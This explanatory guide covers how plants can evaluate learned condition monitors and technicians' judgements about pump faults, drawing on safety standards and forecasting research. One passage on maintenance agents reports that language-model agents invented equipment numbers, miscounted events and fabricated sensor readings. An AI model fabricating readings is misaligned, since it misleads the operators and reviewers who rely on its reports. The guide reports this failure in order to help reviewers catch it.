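Engineers can list most of the ways a mechanical safety device fails. Suppose the cooling-water pump has a relief valve on its discharge pipe, with a spring that holds a disc shut until the pressure overcomes it. The disc may stick to its seat, the spring may weaken so that the valve opens early, the seat may leak, or the valve may fail to close again. The list for a pressure switch is also short, and includes a torn diaphragm, welded contacts and a blocked connection to the pipe.

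Technicians can also test the valve's whole function. In a proof test, they put it on a bench, raise the pressure and note when it opens. Results from many valves give a failure rate. Suppose, for example, that valves of one type stick about once in 100 years of service and the plant tests each valve every two years. A stuck valve goes unnoticed for a year on average, so about 1 valve in 100 is stuck at any moment. Yearly tests would halve that figure.

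Mechanical devices also fail silently, and several can fail from one cause. A stuck valve looks like a working one until the pressure rises. Two valves on the same corrosive line may stick in the same month, and a technician whose gauge reads low will set every valve on the site too high. Safety engineers therefore distinguish random hardware failures, which happen when parts wear out or break by chance, from systematic failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines a systematic failure as one that follows from a definite cause. Such a failure recurs until somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures.

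Nearly all the failures peculiar to a learned monitor are systematic. Its computer can break at random like any other, but a monitor that has learned a wrong pattern from its training data makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same readings. Passing a test is also weaker evidence of reliability for a monitor than for a valve. A valve that opens at 10 bar today will very probably open near 10 bar tomorrow, whatever the plant is making, but a monitor that flags a damaged bearing at full speed may miss the same damage at half speed.

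### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a change that makes current data differ from a model's training data. If the plant runs its pumps more slowly in winter, flow, motor current and vibration all change, and the monitor may flag healthy pumps because their readings look unusual. It may also miss damaged ones, because a worn bearing vibrates less at low speed and can stay within the range that was normal at full speed.

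The effect on an alert's value can be large. Suppose slower running raises the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 5 to 40 per cent without changing the hit rate. The likelihood ratio then falls from 16 to 2, and the positive predictive value falls from 13.9 to 2 per cent.

*From Benchmarks to Production* reports measured results from the deployment of TAMIS, a system that EDF, France's leading electricity producer, built to check its production forecasts for the next day. Each forecast has 48 half-hourly values for a quantity such as a plant's output or a reservoir's volume, and TAMIS compares it with three years of history. Because TAMIS checks forecasts rather than readings from machine sensors, the numbers don't transfer directly to a pump, but the problem is the same.

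TAMIS computes 20 features for each day. EDF's specialists proposed 36 features, and the researchers kept the best ten. The other ten came from experiments with artificial anomalies. One detector scores how rare each value is, and a second scores how far it lies beyond past extremes. A model trained on labelled days combines the two scores.

The researchers tested TAMIS on 6,931 labelled days and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and hit rate across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

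| Dataset | Labelled days | Anomalies | Best detector on raw data | TAMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed** | 5,813 | 307 | 0.228 | 0.837 |
| **Hydraulic** | 540 | 57 | 0.297 | 0.585 |
| **Thermal** | 578 | 12 | 0.072 | 0.555 |

The features clearly helped, since the same standard detectors did far worse on the raw series. A larger ensemble scored slightly higher than TAMIS on the mixed set (0.856) but lower on the thermal set (0.522), and TAMIS ran 2.4 times as fast.

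To imitate deployment, the researchers also trained TAMIS on the mixed set alone and tested it on the other two. Its score on the thermal data fell by about 34 per cent. The paper reports a 53 per cent loss for one of the two detectors used alone, although the scores in its main results (0.792 and 0.229) would imply about 71 per cent. The mixed set already contained series from both thermal and hydraulic plants, so a monitor can lose accuracy on new series even from a kind of plant it was trained on.

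Part of the thermal loss may be due to the rarity of anomalies, because this score tends to fall as anomalies become rarer. They made up 2 per cent of the thermal days and 5 per cent of the mixed ones. Twelve anomalies are also too few for a precise figure. The hydraulic result is better evidence of a real loss, because anomalies were twice as common there as in the mixed set and TAMIS still scored much lower.

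Most of the false positives in daily use came from events unlike the training data, but the paper gives no count, so the share could be anywhere above half. To address this on a new unit, EDF starts with a general model and retrains it using labels from experts who accept or reject its alerts. This should reduce false alarms, but it does less to reveal anomalies the model missed, because the experts mostly label days that the model ranked as suspicious.

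A reviewer can often recognise a shift because it tends to produce alerts on many machines at once, starting on the day the plant changed speed, product or supplier. This pattern is easier to spot when the software shows the operating conditions beside each alert.

### Incidental cues

A model can learn any difference between the faulty and healthy examples in its training data, including differences that come only from how people collected the data. Suppose a plant fitted new vibration sensors only to pumps it already suspected of wear. A model could then learn to detect the new sensor's electrical noise instead of wear, score very well in testing and be useless at a site where every pump has the new sensor.

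Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested models on 24 public datasets from machines and industrial processes. They found that the way three of these datasets were collected or prepared had left a shortcut of this sort. In one of the three, on air-handling units, the shortcut involved time. If all the faulty recordings come from one month, for example, a model can score well by recognising the month.

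Models can also learn a shortcut when researchers split one long recording between the training and test sets, because a model can then recognise the recording instead of the fault. Chen and colleagues avoid this by holding out whole machines wherever the data allow. They also reimplemented three published methods for a well-known set of bearing data, holding out one bearing for each condition. The original papers reported accuracies of 99.7 to 99.9 per cent, but the reimplementations reached only 58 to 67 per cent. The original methods may have learned to recognise individual bearings, but Chen and colleagues couldn't obtain the original data split, so they could not confirm that their test matched the published ones.

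An alert that depends mainly on a feature with no physical connection to the suspected fault is a warning sign for reviewers. Engineers can test for this dependence directly by running the monitor on a healthy machine with that feature, such as a fault-free pump fitted with the same new sensor.

### Slow damage that becomes normal

Many monitors update their baseline as new data arrive, which lets them adapt to harmless changes but also to damage. Suppose vibration on the cooling-water pump starts at 2.0 millimetres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and rises by 0.02 each week, reaching 2.8 after 40 weeks. A monitor that still uses the original average places this reading 4 standard deviations above normal. One that uses the average of the previous ten weeks, 2.69, places it only 0.55 standard deviations above normal, too little to prompt an investigation.

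*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect over a much shorter period. The study applied TimesFM, a general forecasting model trained on time series from many fields, to data from a water-treatment plant. The model predicted the next readings from the previous 100, and the size of its error served as the anomaly score. The score jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between, because by then all 100 previous readings were anomalous too. The method's F1 score was close to zero.

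A far simpler method scored 0.833 on the same benchmark. It fits one fixed description of normal behaviour to the whole training period, so a lasting anomaly continues to look unusual. The comparison covers one general model on one dataset, but the explanation applies to any monitor whose reference period moves.

Retraining can have the same effect more slowly. ISO/IEC's report warns that continual updating can steer a model away from rare but real behaviour, and that it undermines earlier testing because the model has since changed.

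Reviewers should be suspicious when an alert clears without a repair. The plant can keep a second, frozen baseline from just after the pump's last overhaul and plot current readings against it. This baseline will also flag every legitimate change, so engineers will sometimes have to reset it, but they should do so only after an inspection has found the pump healthy.

### Sensor faults that look like machine faults

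The monitor receives numbers from sensors, so it may not be able to tell a failing bearing from a loose accelerometer, since both can produce unusual vibration readings and a high score. Missing a real fault is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If a sensor freezes while the pump is healthy, it may keep reporting a healthy value as the bearing wears out.

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* tested models on building-energy data with artificial events added. Spikes and sudden drops were fairly easy to detect, but stuck and flat readings were hard for every model tested. The monitors flagged large forecasting errors, and a reading that stays near its forecast doesn't produce one, so better training alone may not help.

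A separate check on the sensor can catch faulty readings. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system designed to warn operators about hydrogen leaks while a ship takes on fuel. Its input guard checks the format, range and integrity of the data before they reach the model. A range check alone would let a frozen but plausible value through, so the guard should also reject readings that vary too little. Missing readings can also point to a problem, so EDF's researchers kept the number of missing values as a feature.

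The reviewer should compare each suspicious channel with those that are physically linked to it. If one accelerometer suddenly shows three times its usual vibration while a second one on the same housing shows no change, the first sensor is more likely to be faulty than the machine. A technician with a hand-held meter can usually confirm which it is in a few minutes.

### High scores on unfamiliar readings

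A fault classifier usually divides a total probability of 100 per cent among the faults on its list. Suppose the list contains imbalance, misalignment and bearing wear, and a set of pump readings receives raw scores of 1, 2 and 6. The standard conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives bearing wear about 98 per cent. But the pump's actual fault may be cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse in the water. The classifier can't assign cavitation any probability because it isn't on the list. The 98 per cent means only that the readings resemble bearing wear much more than imbalance or misalignment.

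Some models report their uncertainty more usefully. Flehmig and colleagues forecast hydrogen concentrations with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose error bands generally widen for inputs far from the training data. In their tests, the bands matched the actual errors well, but the data came from an open-ended rectangular channel, because the researchers knew of no public dataset from the space on a ship where the fuel lines connect to the tank. Someone would have to check the bands on a real ship before a crew relied on them.

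A reviewer should therefore ask for a measure of how unfamiliar the readings are, separate from the fault score. A confident diagnosis based on unfamiliar readings is a reason to inspect the pump, but not to order the part named in the diagnosis.

### The same mistake across a fleet

A plant that copies one model to 200 pumps also copies the model's mistakes. If each of 200 relief valves has a 1 in 100 chance of being stuck and the valves fail independently, about two will be stuck on average, and the chance of ten or more is roughly 1 in 25,000. But if the shared model can't detect when a new type of seal fails, it may miss that failure on every pump that has one.

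A common protection against failure is to add a second device. Two devices that each fail 1 time in 100 will fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. Two models with the same failure rate that share half their failures will fail together about 1 time in 200, fifty times as often. Adding a third model that shares the same half barely helps, whereas three independent devices would all fail together 1 time in a million. Two models that share only a tenth of their failures still fail together about 1 time in 900.

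Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, and they apply it to valves and switches too. It could be high for learned models, because different designs are often trained on the same data. All three bearing methods that Chen and colleagues reimplemented mistook inner-ring damage for outer-ring damage on the bearings held out of training, so a vote among them would have given the same wrong answer.

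Another of their experiments shows how design choices can produce shared errors. The researchers had a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, build a predictor for each machine. They then described the method in a few hundred words and gave the description to a stronger agent, which wrote its own code. The new code shared only 1 to 3 per cent of its lines with the original, but its predictions were identical in 16 of the 44 comparisons that could show a difference. Two vendors who follow the same method could likewise sell a plant two products that fail together.

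Combining monitors that use different methods can help. On unfamiliar data, EDF's two detectors combined lost less of their score than either did alone. A physics-based model or a fixed-threshold alarm may complement a learned monitor better than another learned monitor would, though a fault in any sensor they share will still affect both.

A plant can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by running both on the same seeded faults. Suppose each misses 10 of 50. If the misses were independent, about 2 faults would escape both monitors. If 7 do, the second monitor catches only 3 of the 10 that the first missed. In service, identical alerts across a fleet just after a model update suggest a shared error, and so do several machines of the same type failing without warning.

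### General-purpose models and maintenance agents

Time-series foundation models, such as TimesFM, are large models trained on data from many fields. A plant can use one with little or no training on data from its own machines, which is attractive for a new pump with no operating history. Recent tests have given conflicting results about how well this works.

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, a foundation model called MOMENT had an AUC of 0.73 on simulated jet engines, while a small autoencoder fitted to healthy data from such engines reached 0.96 with about one ten-thousandth of the storage. Neither MOMENT nor a simple fitted detector did well on recordings of pump sounds, where MOMENT scored 0.55, close to guessing, and the fitted detector scored 0.69. Another foundation model, TimesFM, gave the best forecasts of building electricity use but was only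 slightly better than the fitted models at ranking the inserted anomalies.

The foundation models in that test had no training on the target machines. Chen and colleagues trained two of them further for each task, but the results were still weak. On their scale, 0 means no better than a simple baseline and 100 means no errors, and the two models averaged 12.5 and 11.2. More careful tuning might have raised both scores.

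Two earlier papers are more favourable. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) introduces a detector that, without training on the target data, ranked first in 35 of 64 comparisons against methods that had been trained on it. But a simple measure of changing variance was also competitive on several datasets. In *RATFM* (2025), foundation models beat other existing methods without further training, and did better still when given a similar past example.

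These results differ partly because the datasets contain different anomalies. A pretrained detector may detect sudden changes well but slow wear poorly, so a high average across many benchmarks is weak evidence that it will work well on one particular pump. A plant can run a small fitted model beside the foundation model in silent mode and keep the foundation model only if it catches more real faults for the same number of alerts.

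Companies are also testing language-model agents for maintenance work. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes an IBM benchmark of more than 140 questions, based on industrial scenarios, that require agents to use sensor data, knowledge of failure modes, forecasting models and work orders. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examines failures on this benchmark and finds that agents invented equipment numbers, miscounted events and fabricated sensor readings.

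A fabricated reading, unlike a false alarm, has no measurement behind it to interpret. The reviewer can catch it by looking up the equipment number and raw reading in the plant's records. According to the same paper, ordinary database queries, which return the same answer each time, should handle counting and look-ups.

Success on a benchmark also doesn't show that an agent will make good use of the monitors a plant already has. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) points out that recent industrial benchmarks test whether a language model can solve problems or use tools, not how well it combines the evidence. A plant that puts an agent between its monitors and its reviewer should therefore compare the agent's conclusions with the monitors' own output on past faults.

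Agents can also build monitors. In tests by Chen and colleagues, each agent had two hours to study data from some machines and deliver a program, which the researchers tested on machines outside that data. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 43 on the 100-point scale. Only 6 of 30 implementations of published methods beat its own designs.

Even so, 5 of Astra's 58 programs were worse than the simple baseline. Two runs of the same agent on the same dataset could differ by more than 30 points. Qwen3.6, a model small enough to run on a plant's own hardware, failed to produce a working program in 29 per cent of its runs. A plant should therefore test each monitor an agent builds, including rebuilt versions of old ones, because the agent's average result is weak evidence of how any single program will perform.

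### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers who follow it identify a hazardous event, define a safety function that keeps the equipment in a safe state, and set how reliable that function must be. They estimate the rate of random hardware failures and control systematic failures through specification, design and testing. This approach works best when they can write down what the function should do before they build it.

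ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that developers of learned models rely less on a specification and more on data. It adds that mature safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some forbid it. The report divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety standards, class II only partly, and class III not at all with known techniques. The report also sorts AI by its role, as shown below with invented examples for the pump.

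| Usage level | Role of the AI | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A model trips the pump |
| **A2** | Part of the safety system, cannot make automatic decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the trip's electronics |
| **B1, B2** | Used only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automatic decisions | A model helps engineers to design the trip |
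| **C** | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Alerts prompt repairs that make trips less frequent |
| **D** | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate computer ranks pumps by energy use |

The hydrogen system shows how hard the last distinction can be to draw. An independent emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, stops the fuelling when the gas is concentrated enough to burn. The learned model only forecasts the leak for the operators, so Flehmig and colleagues assign it to level D. But they also want its forecasts to help operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. Level C seems to fit better, because ISO/IEC's example for that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act.

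In their design, the forecast and the shutdown can also use the same sensors. A faulty model can't disable the shutdown, but a sensor that reads low could cause errors in both the forecast and the shutdown. A plant that keeps a learned monitor separate from the shutdown should therefore check the sensors as well as the software.

TR 5469 suggests three ways to contain a model's errors: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the output within safe limits, and several models whose outputs are combined or put to a vote. The redundancy arithmetic above is a reason for caution about the third. If the models learned from the same data, a conventional backup will usually offer more protection than adding another model to the vote.

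The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, which its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that the first part sets requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI, its British counterpart, describes the document as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still describe the new standard as under development. A vendor who claims to follow TR 5469 is therefore claiming only to have followed guidance, and the buyer still needs the vendor's test results.

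### The conditions behind a measured weight

A monitor's likelihood ratio applies only to conditions like those in which engineers measured it, including how they scored the test. Papers on a standard set of simulated jet engines, for example, usually cap the true remaining life at 125 flight cycles before calculating the error. With that cap, Chen and colleagues found errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles for three of the four methods they rebuilt. When they built and scored the methods for the engines' actual remaining life, which is what a maintenance planner needs to predict, all four erred by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines.

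The plant should record its test result together with the pump models, speeds, loads, seasons, products, sensor types and software version that the test covered. The monitoring system can then mark any alert that arises outside those conditions. If the cooling-water pump triggers an alert at a speed the test didn't cover, the measured ratio of 16 doesn't apply. The crew should inspect the pump if the process allows it, and record what they find as the first result for that speed.

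## When an operator's judgement deserves weight

The technician who says the cooling-water pump is fine is making a prediction, as the monitor is, and the reviewer needs to know roughly how accurate his predictions are. Few plants have a record of them, but psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and their results give the reviewer a reasonable starting point.

### Experts against formulas

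In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The outcomes included academic success, violence and reoffending. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians' neglect of base rates.

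In 2000, Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formula was better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were better in 8. Because nearly half the studies were ties, "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary, although a tie still favours the formula if it costs less to run. The review excluded studies of non-human outcomes such as the weather, which would also rule out studies of pumps, so its count is only indirect evidence about technicians.

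The experts did poorly partly because they were inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It added no information the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, while people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice.

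The weights may matter less than one would expect. Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in the 1970s that a formula could outdo experts even if it gave every factor equal weight, as long as a person chose sensible factors and knew whether a high or low value of each was bad. A plant can build such a formula for its pump in an afternoon. Engineers express vibration, bearing temperature and motor current as standard deviations above their normal averages and add them up, so a pump at 2, 1 and 0.5 scores 3.5. The plant should compare both the technician and the learned monitor with this score, because either may provide no useful information beyond it.

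The formulas outperformed clinicians by picking up weak cues and applying them consistently. They were still often wrong, though less often than the clinicians, and the studies did not show clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. Kahneman and Klein don't conclude from these results that experts are inept.

### How experienced people recognise trouble

Gary Klein studied how commanders of firefighting crews make decisions. The commanders usually considered only one course of action, though he and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two. They recognized a familiar pattern in the fire, and it suggested an action. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't make it work. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. It allowed commanders to judge, for example, when a building was likely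 to collapse.

A study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit is closer to the pump problem. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical and nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned the cues into a training programme.

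This is good evidence that people can use real cues they can't name. But like the interviews with machine-tool workers, it can't show how often they are right, because a nurse is less likely to remember an infant who worried her and stayed well. Researchers in Klein's tradition also usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, whereas the studies behind Meehl's conclusion counted correct predictions. Both sides could therefore be right about the same person, who may predict better than any colleague but less accurately than a formula.

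### Facts the formula lacks

Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are too rare to have been included in it.

Plant technicians sometimes know similar facts. A technician may know that a contractor knocked the cooling-water pump's accelerometer loose an hour before the monitor flagged the pump. Or he may know that the pump ran dry for ten minutes on the night shift, though the monitor has raised no alarm. His judgement then deserves a great deal of weight, even if his general record is poor.

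Most reasons for an override are weaker than a broken leg, which is easy to verify and would clearly affect someone's plans for an evening out. An operator may be right that a pump has always run rough, but a monitor trained on that pump's history probably already accounts for it. The reviewer should ask whether a second person could check the fact and whether the monitor's data already reflect it.

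### Conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, because much of Kahneman's work had shown intuitive judgement failing and much of Klein's had shown it succeeding. They found that they agreed on most points. They argue that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. An experienced nurse usually meets both conditions, but a stock picker does not, because public information contains almost no valid cues to future prices.

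Operators can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, if a technician opens every pump he suspects is faulty and lets grit into the bearing each time, the pumps will fail and seem to confirm his suspicions.

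The reviewer can't judge from the technician's confidence whether the technician meets the conditions, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. Klein has found that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, tend to decline questions outside their competence. A technician who sometimes says "I don't know" may therefore deserve more trust.

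A person's expertise also varies from task to task. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. The reviewer should therefore apply the conditions to each judgement separately.

**A familiar bearing noise.** Damage to a bearing changes its sound in fairly regular ways, and the technician has heard this pump for eleven years. If he has also seen what crews found inside the bearings he worried about, he meets both conditions, and his concern deserves considerable weight. If the crews never told him what they found, his experience counts for much less. Even when he meets both conditions, his all-clear deserves less weight than his concern, because instruments can often detect early bearing damage before anyone can hear it.

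When nobody at the plant has seen a failure before, the technician has had no chance to learn its cues. The monitor is probably no better off, since Kahneman and Klein say an algorithm needs a body of similar cases. However, they regard noticing that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of real expertise. If the technician says "I've never heard it do that", that is a good reason to inspect the pump, but he is guessing if he goes on to name the failed part.

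Both conditions are doubtful when a technician forecasts how long a bearing will last. Identical bearings in the test described earlier failed after widely varying times, and the technician seldom learns how long a worn bearing would have lasted, because the crew replaces it first. He may be very good at detecting damage but poor at judging whether a bearing has three weeks left or ten, and his success at detecting damage may make him overconfident in his forecasts. A statistical forecast based on enough complete life records should usually get more weight than his estimate, though neither may be precise enough to plan around.

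Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to do clearly better than people when cues are so reliable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. For example, checking that a pressure stays below 8 bar all night takes no intuition, but a person watching it at four in the morning is likely to miss something.

### People who adjust statistical forecasts

Supply-chain companies can test expert adjustments on far more cases than any plant can. Their software forecasts demand for each product, and planners raise or lower some of the forecasts, then see the actual sales within a week or a month. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often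 reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), counts how often planners at least moved the forecast in the right direction. The table divides adjustments into small and large at the median size.

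| Adjustment | Right direction, three manufacturers | Right direction, one retailer |
|---|---|---|
| **Small, upward** | 55% | 36% |
| **Large, upward** | 74% | 61% |
| **Small, downward** | 63% | 77% |
| **Large, downward** | 79% | 82% |

The retailer's planners got the direction wrong more often than not when they made small upward adjustments. Their upward adjustments of all sizes roughly doubled the average error, from 32 to 65 per cent, partly because even those in the right direction were often too large. Downward adjustments at the manufacturers cut the average error from 47 to 27 per cent.

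The most likely explanation for the effect of size is that planners made large changes when they had reliable information, such as news of a promotion, and small ones when they only felt that the forecast looked wrong. Fildes and colleagues used size as a stand-in for the reliability of the information, which they could not observe directly. They also found that the retailer's software was less accurate than a forecast that repeated the latest sales figure, so some adjustments there may have helped only because the software was poor. A plant that replaces a bad monitor with a good one should likewise expect its operators' overrides to help less than before.

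Planners also seem to have learned little from their mistakes. At the manufacturers, 33 per cent of the adjustments that followed a wrong-way adjustment also went the wrong way, compared with 32 per cent of all adjustments. In a laboratory experiment that the working paper cites, people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed that they were losing money as a result.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is less favourable to the planners than the earlier work. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. It found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often appeared to respond to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias improved them.

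Demand planners get more regular feedback than technicians, so their poor results are a warning for plants. But technicians can inspect the machine they are judging, which planners can't do with future sales. The bias towards optimism may carry over, because a technician under pressure to keep production running may be too quick to say a machine is fine. The plant can check this by comparing how often crews find damage after an all-clear with the probability the technician stated. Small changes to a remaining-life forecast also deserve suspicion. If a technician wants to move a bearing replacement from week 20 to week 21 but can't give a specific fact to support the change, the maintenance planner should leave the date alone.

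### Judges who override a risk score

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The algorithm predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a stricter judge would not look more accurate just by detaining more people.

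Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the rest, so seniority would not have identified them, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

To find out how the successful judges made their decisions, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded information. This resembles Goldberg's test of the clinicians. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they were using relevant facts from outside the record. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions, so anything else they considered mostly added noise.

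The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable gain in safety. Operators are likely to overreact in a similar way in the week after a pump fails catastrophically, when every pump may sound suspicious. But the earlier failure is relevant if both pumps have bearings from the same faulty batch.

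The 10 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to technicians. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, also reports that some judges outperform the algorithm, but notes that the underlying study covered only 62 judges. It calls the result suggestive evidence that these judges are better at picking out relevant information. Courts are also a poor place to develop expertise. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that experienced court judges and clinical psychologists performed poorly, while grain inspectors, livestock judges and test pilots had real expertise. A technician who inspects the inside of the machines he worries about gets better feedback than a judge, so a larger share of technicians may add useful judgement.

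Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, used records of individual decisions in heavy-truck maintenance to examine how expert technicians' repair choices changed when an AI tool began predicting breakdowns. A plant that wants to make the same comparison needs records from before its crew saw any alerts, so it should start recording technicians' judgements while the monitor is still in silent mode.

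### Keeping score

The record can be short. The operator writes down the suspected fault, the probability that it is present and the reason before anyone opens the machine, and preferably before seeing the monitor's output. The reviewer adds the date by which the answer should be known and later records what the inspection found, using the same definition of a fault as for the monitor.

The log should cover the operator's all-clears as well as their concerns. Otherwise it will show their false alarms but not the faults they missed. Filling in a form for all 200 pumps every week is impractical, so the operator can record every concern, every opinion on an alert, and their view of five randomly chosen pumps each week. The random inspections that test the monitor for missed faults can also test the operator's all-clears.

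The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0. Lower scores are better. A technician who gives a 5 per cent chance of a fault scores 0.0025 if the pump is healthy and 0.9025 if it is faulty. He can expect the best score by stating what he believes, so he has no reason to exaggerate.

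Suppose two technicians each estimate the chance of a fault in the same 40 flagged pumps, and crews find faults in 6. Giving every pump the base rate for this group, 15 per cent, would score 0.128. The first technician gives 30 pumps a 5 per cent chance, and 1 of them is faulty. He gives the other 10 a 50 per cent chance, and 5 of them are faulty. His score is 0.087, which is better than 0.128, so he can tell faulty pumps from sound ones. The second technician gives every pump a 1 per cent chance. He can claim to have been right about 34 of the 40, but his score is 0.147, which is worse than using the base rate for every pump.

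A plant can also use the bail study's method of comparing at equal rates. If a technician asked for 30 pump inspections last year, the plant compares the damage found in those pumps with the damage found in the monitor's 30 highest-scoring pumps over the same period. Crews have to inspect the pumps on both lists. Otherwise, a technician who asks for more inspections will seem to find more faults simply because crews open more machines.

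With a few hundred records, engineers can repeat Goldberg's test. They fit a simple formula that predicts the technician's judgements from the sensor readings, then check whether he or the formula is more accurate on new cases. If he is, he is probably noticing something the sensors don't measure. If the formula is, the plant can use it and ask him only for facts the formula lacks.

### Information and general distrust

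The reviewer should sort the reasons in the log by whether they add new information. A burning smell, last week's repair or a change of lubricant is new information if the monitor has no data on it. "It does that every winter" interprets data the monitor already has. It may be correct, and somebody can check it against last winter's readings.

"That thing is always wrong" is a different sort of reason because it applies equally to every alert. It may be accurate, since the monitor in the earlier example is wrong in about six alerts out of seven, but the positive predictive value of 13.9 per cent already accounts for that. A reviewer who lowers the probability again because the technician distrusts the monitor counts the false alarms twice.

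*Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* notes that earlier research has repeatedly found maintenance decision-makers refusing to adopt system-generated advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes as the tendency to discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the available person. Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast among the reasons planners adjust the next one. If a technician's overrides cluster in the days after a false alarm, he may be reacting to that alarm rather than to the pump's condition.

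*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when their insight was less valuable. So the reviewer shouldn't let operators decide how much their own judgement counts.

A persuasive reason doesn't prove that a judgement is right, either. People often can't report accurately why they reached a judgement, and an articulate technician may come up with the reason afterwards. The plant can test this with the log by scoring judgements separately for each type of reason. If crews find damage no more often after "it smells hot" than after "I don't like it", then the smell adds little evidence of damage.

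### When the record is too short

A technician whose judgement was right in 8 of 10 cases has a success rate between about 49 and 94 per cent, a range that hardly separates a good judge from an average one. Faults are rare, so many technicians will have records this short for years.

The plant can start with the crew's average and adjust it gradually for each technician as his results come in. Suppose crews find damage after 30 per cent of all concerns, and a new technician has been right about 3 of his first 4. If the plant counts the crew's average as 20 earlier cases, he starts with 6 out of 20. Adding his own results gives 9 out of 24, or about 38 per cent, which is a safer estimate than the 75 per cent from his 4 cases alone. If he is later right about 30 of his first 40, his estimate rises to 60 per cent. The plant chooses the figure of 20, and it should choose a smaller one if its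 technicians differ widely, because each person's own record is then more informative.

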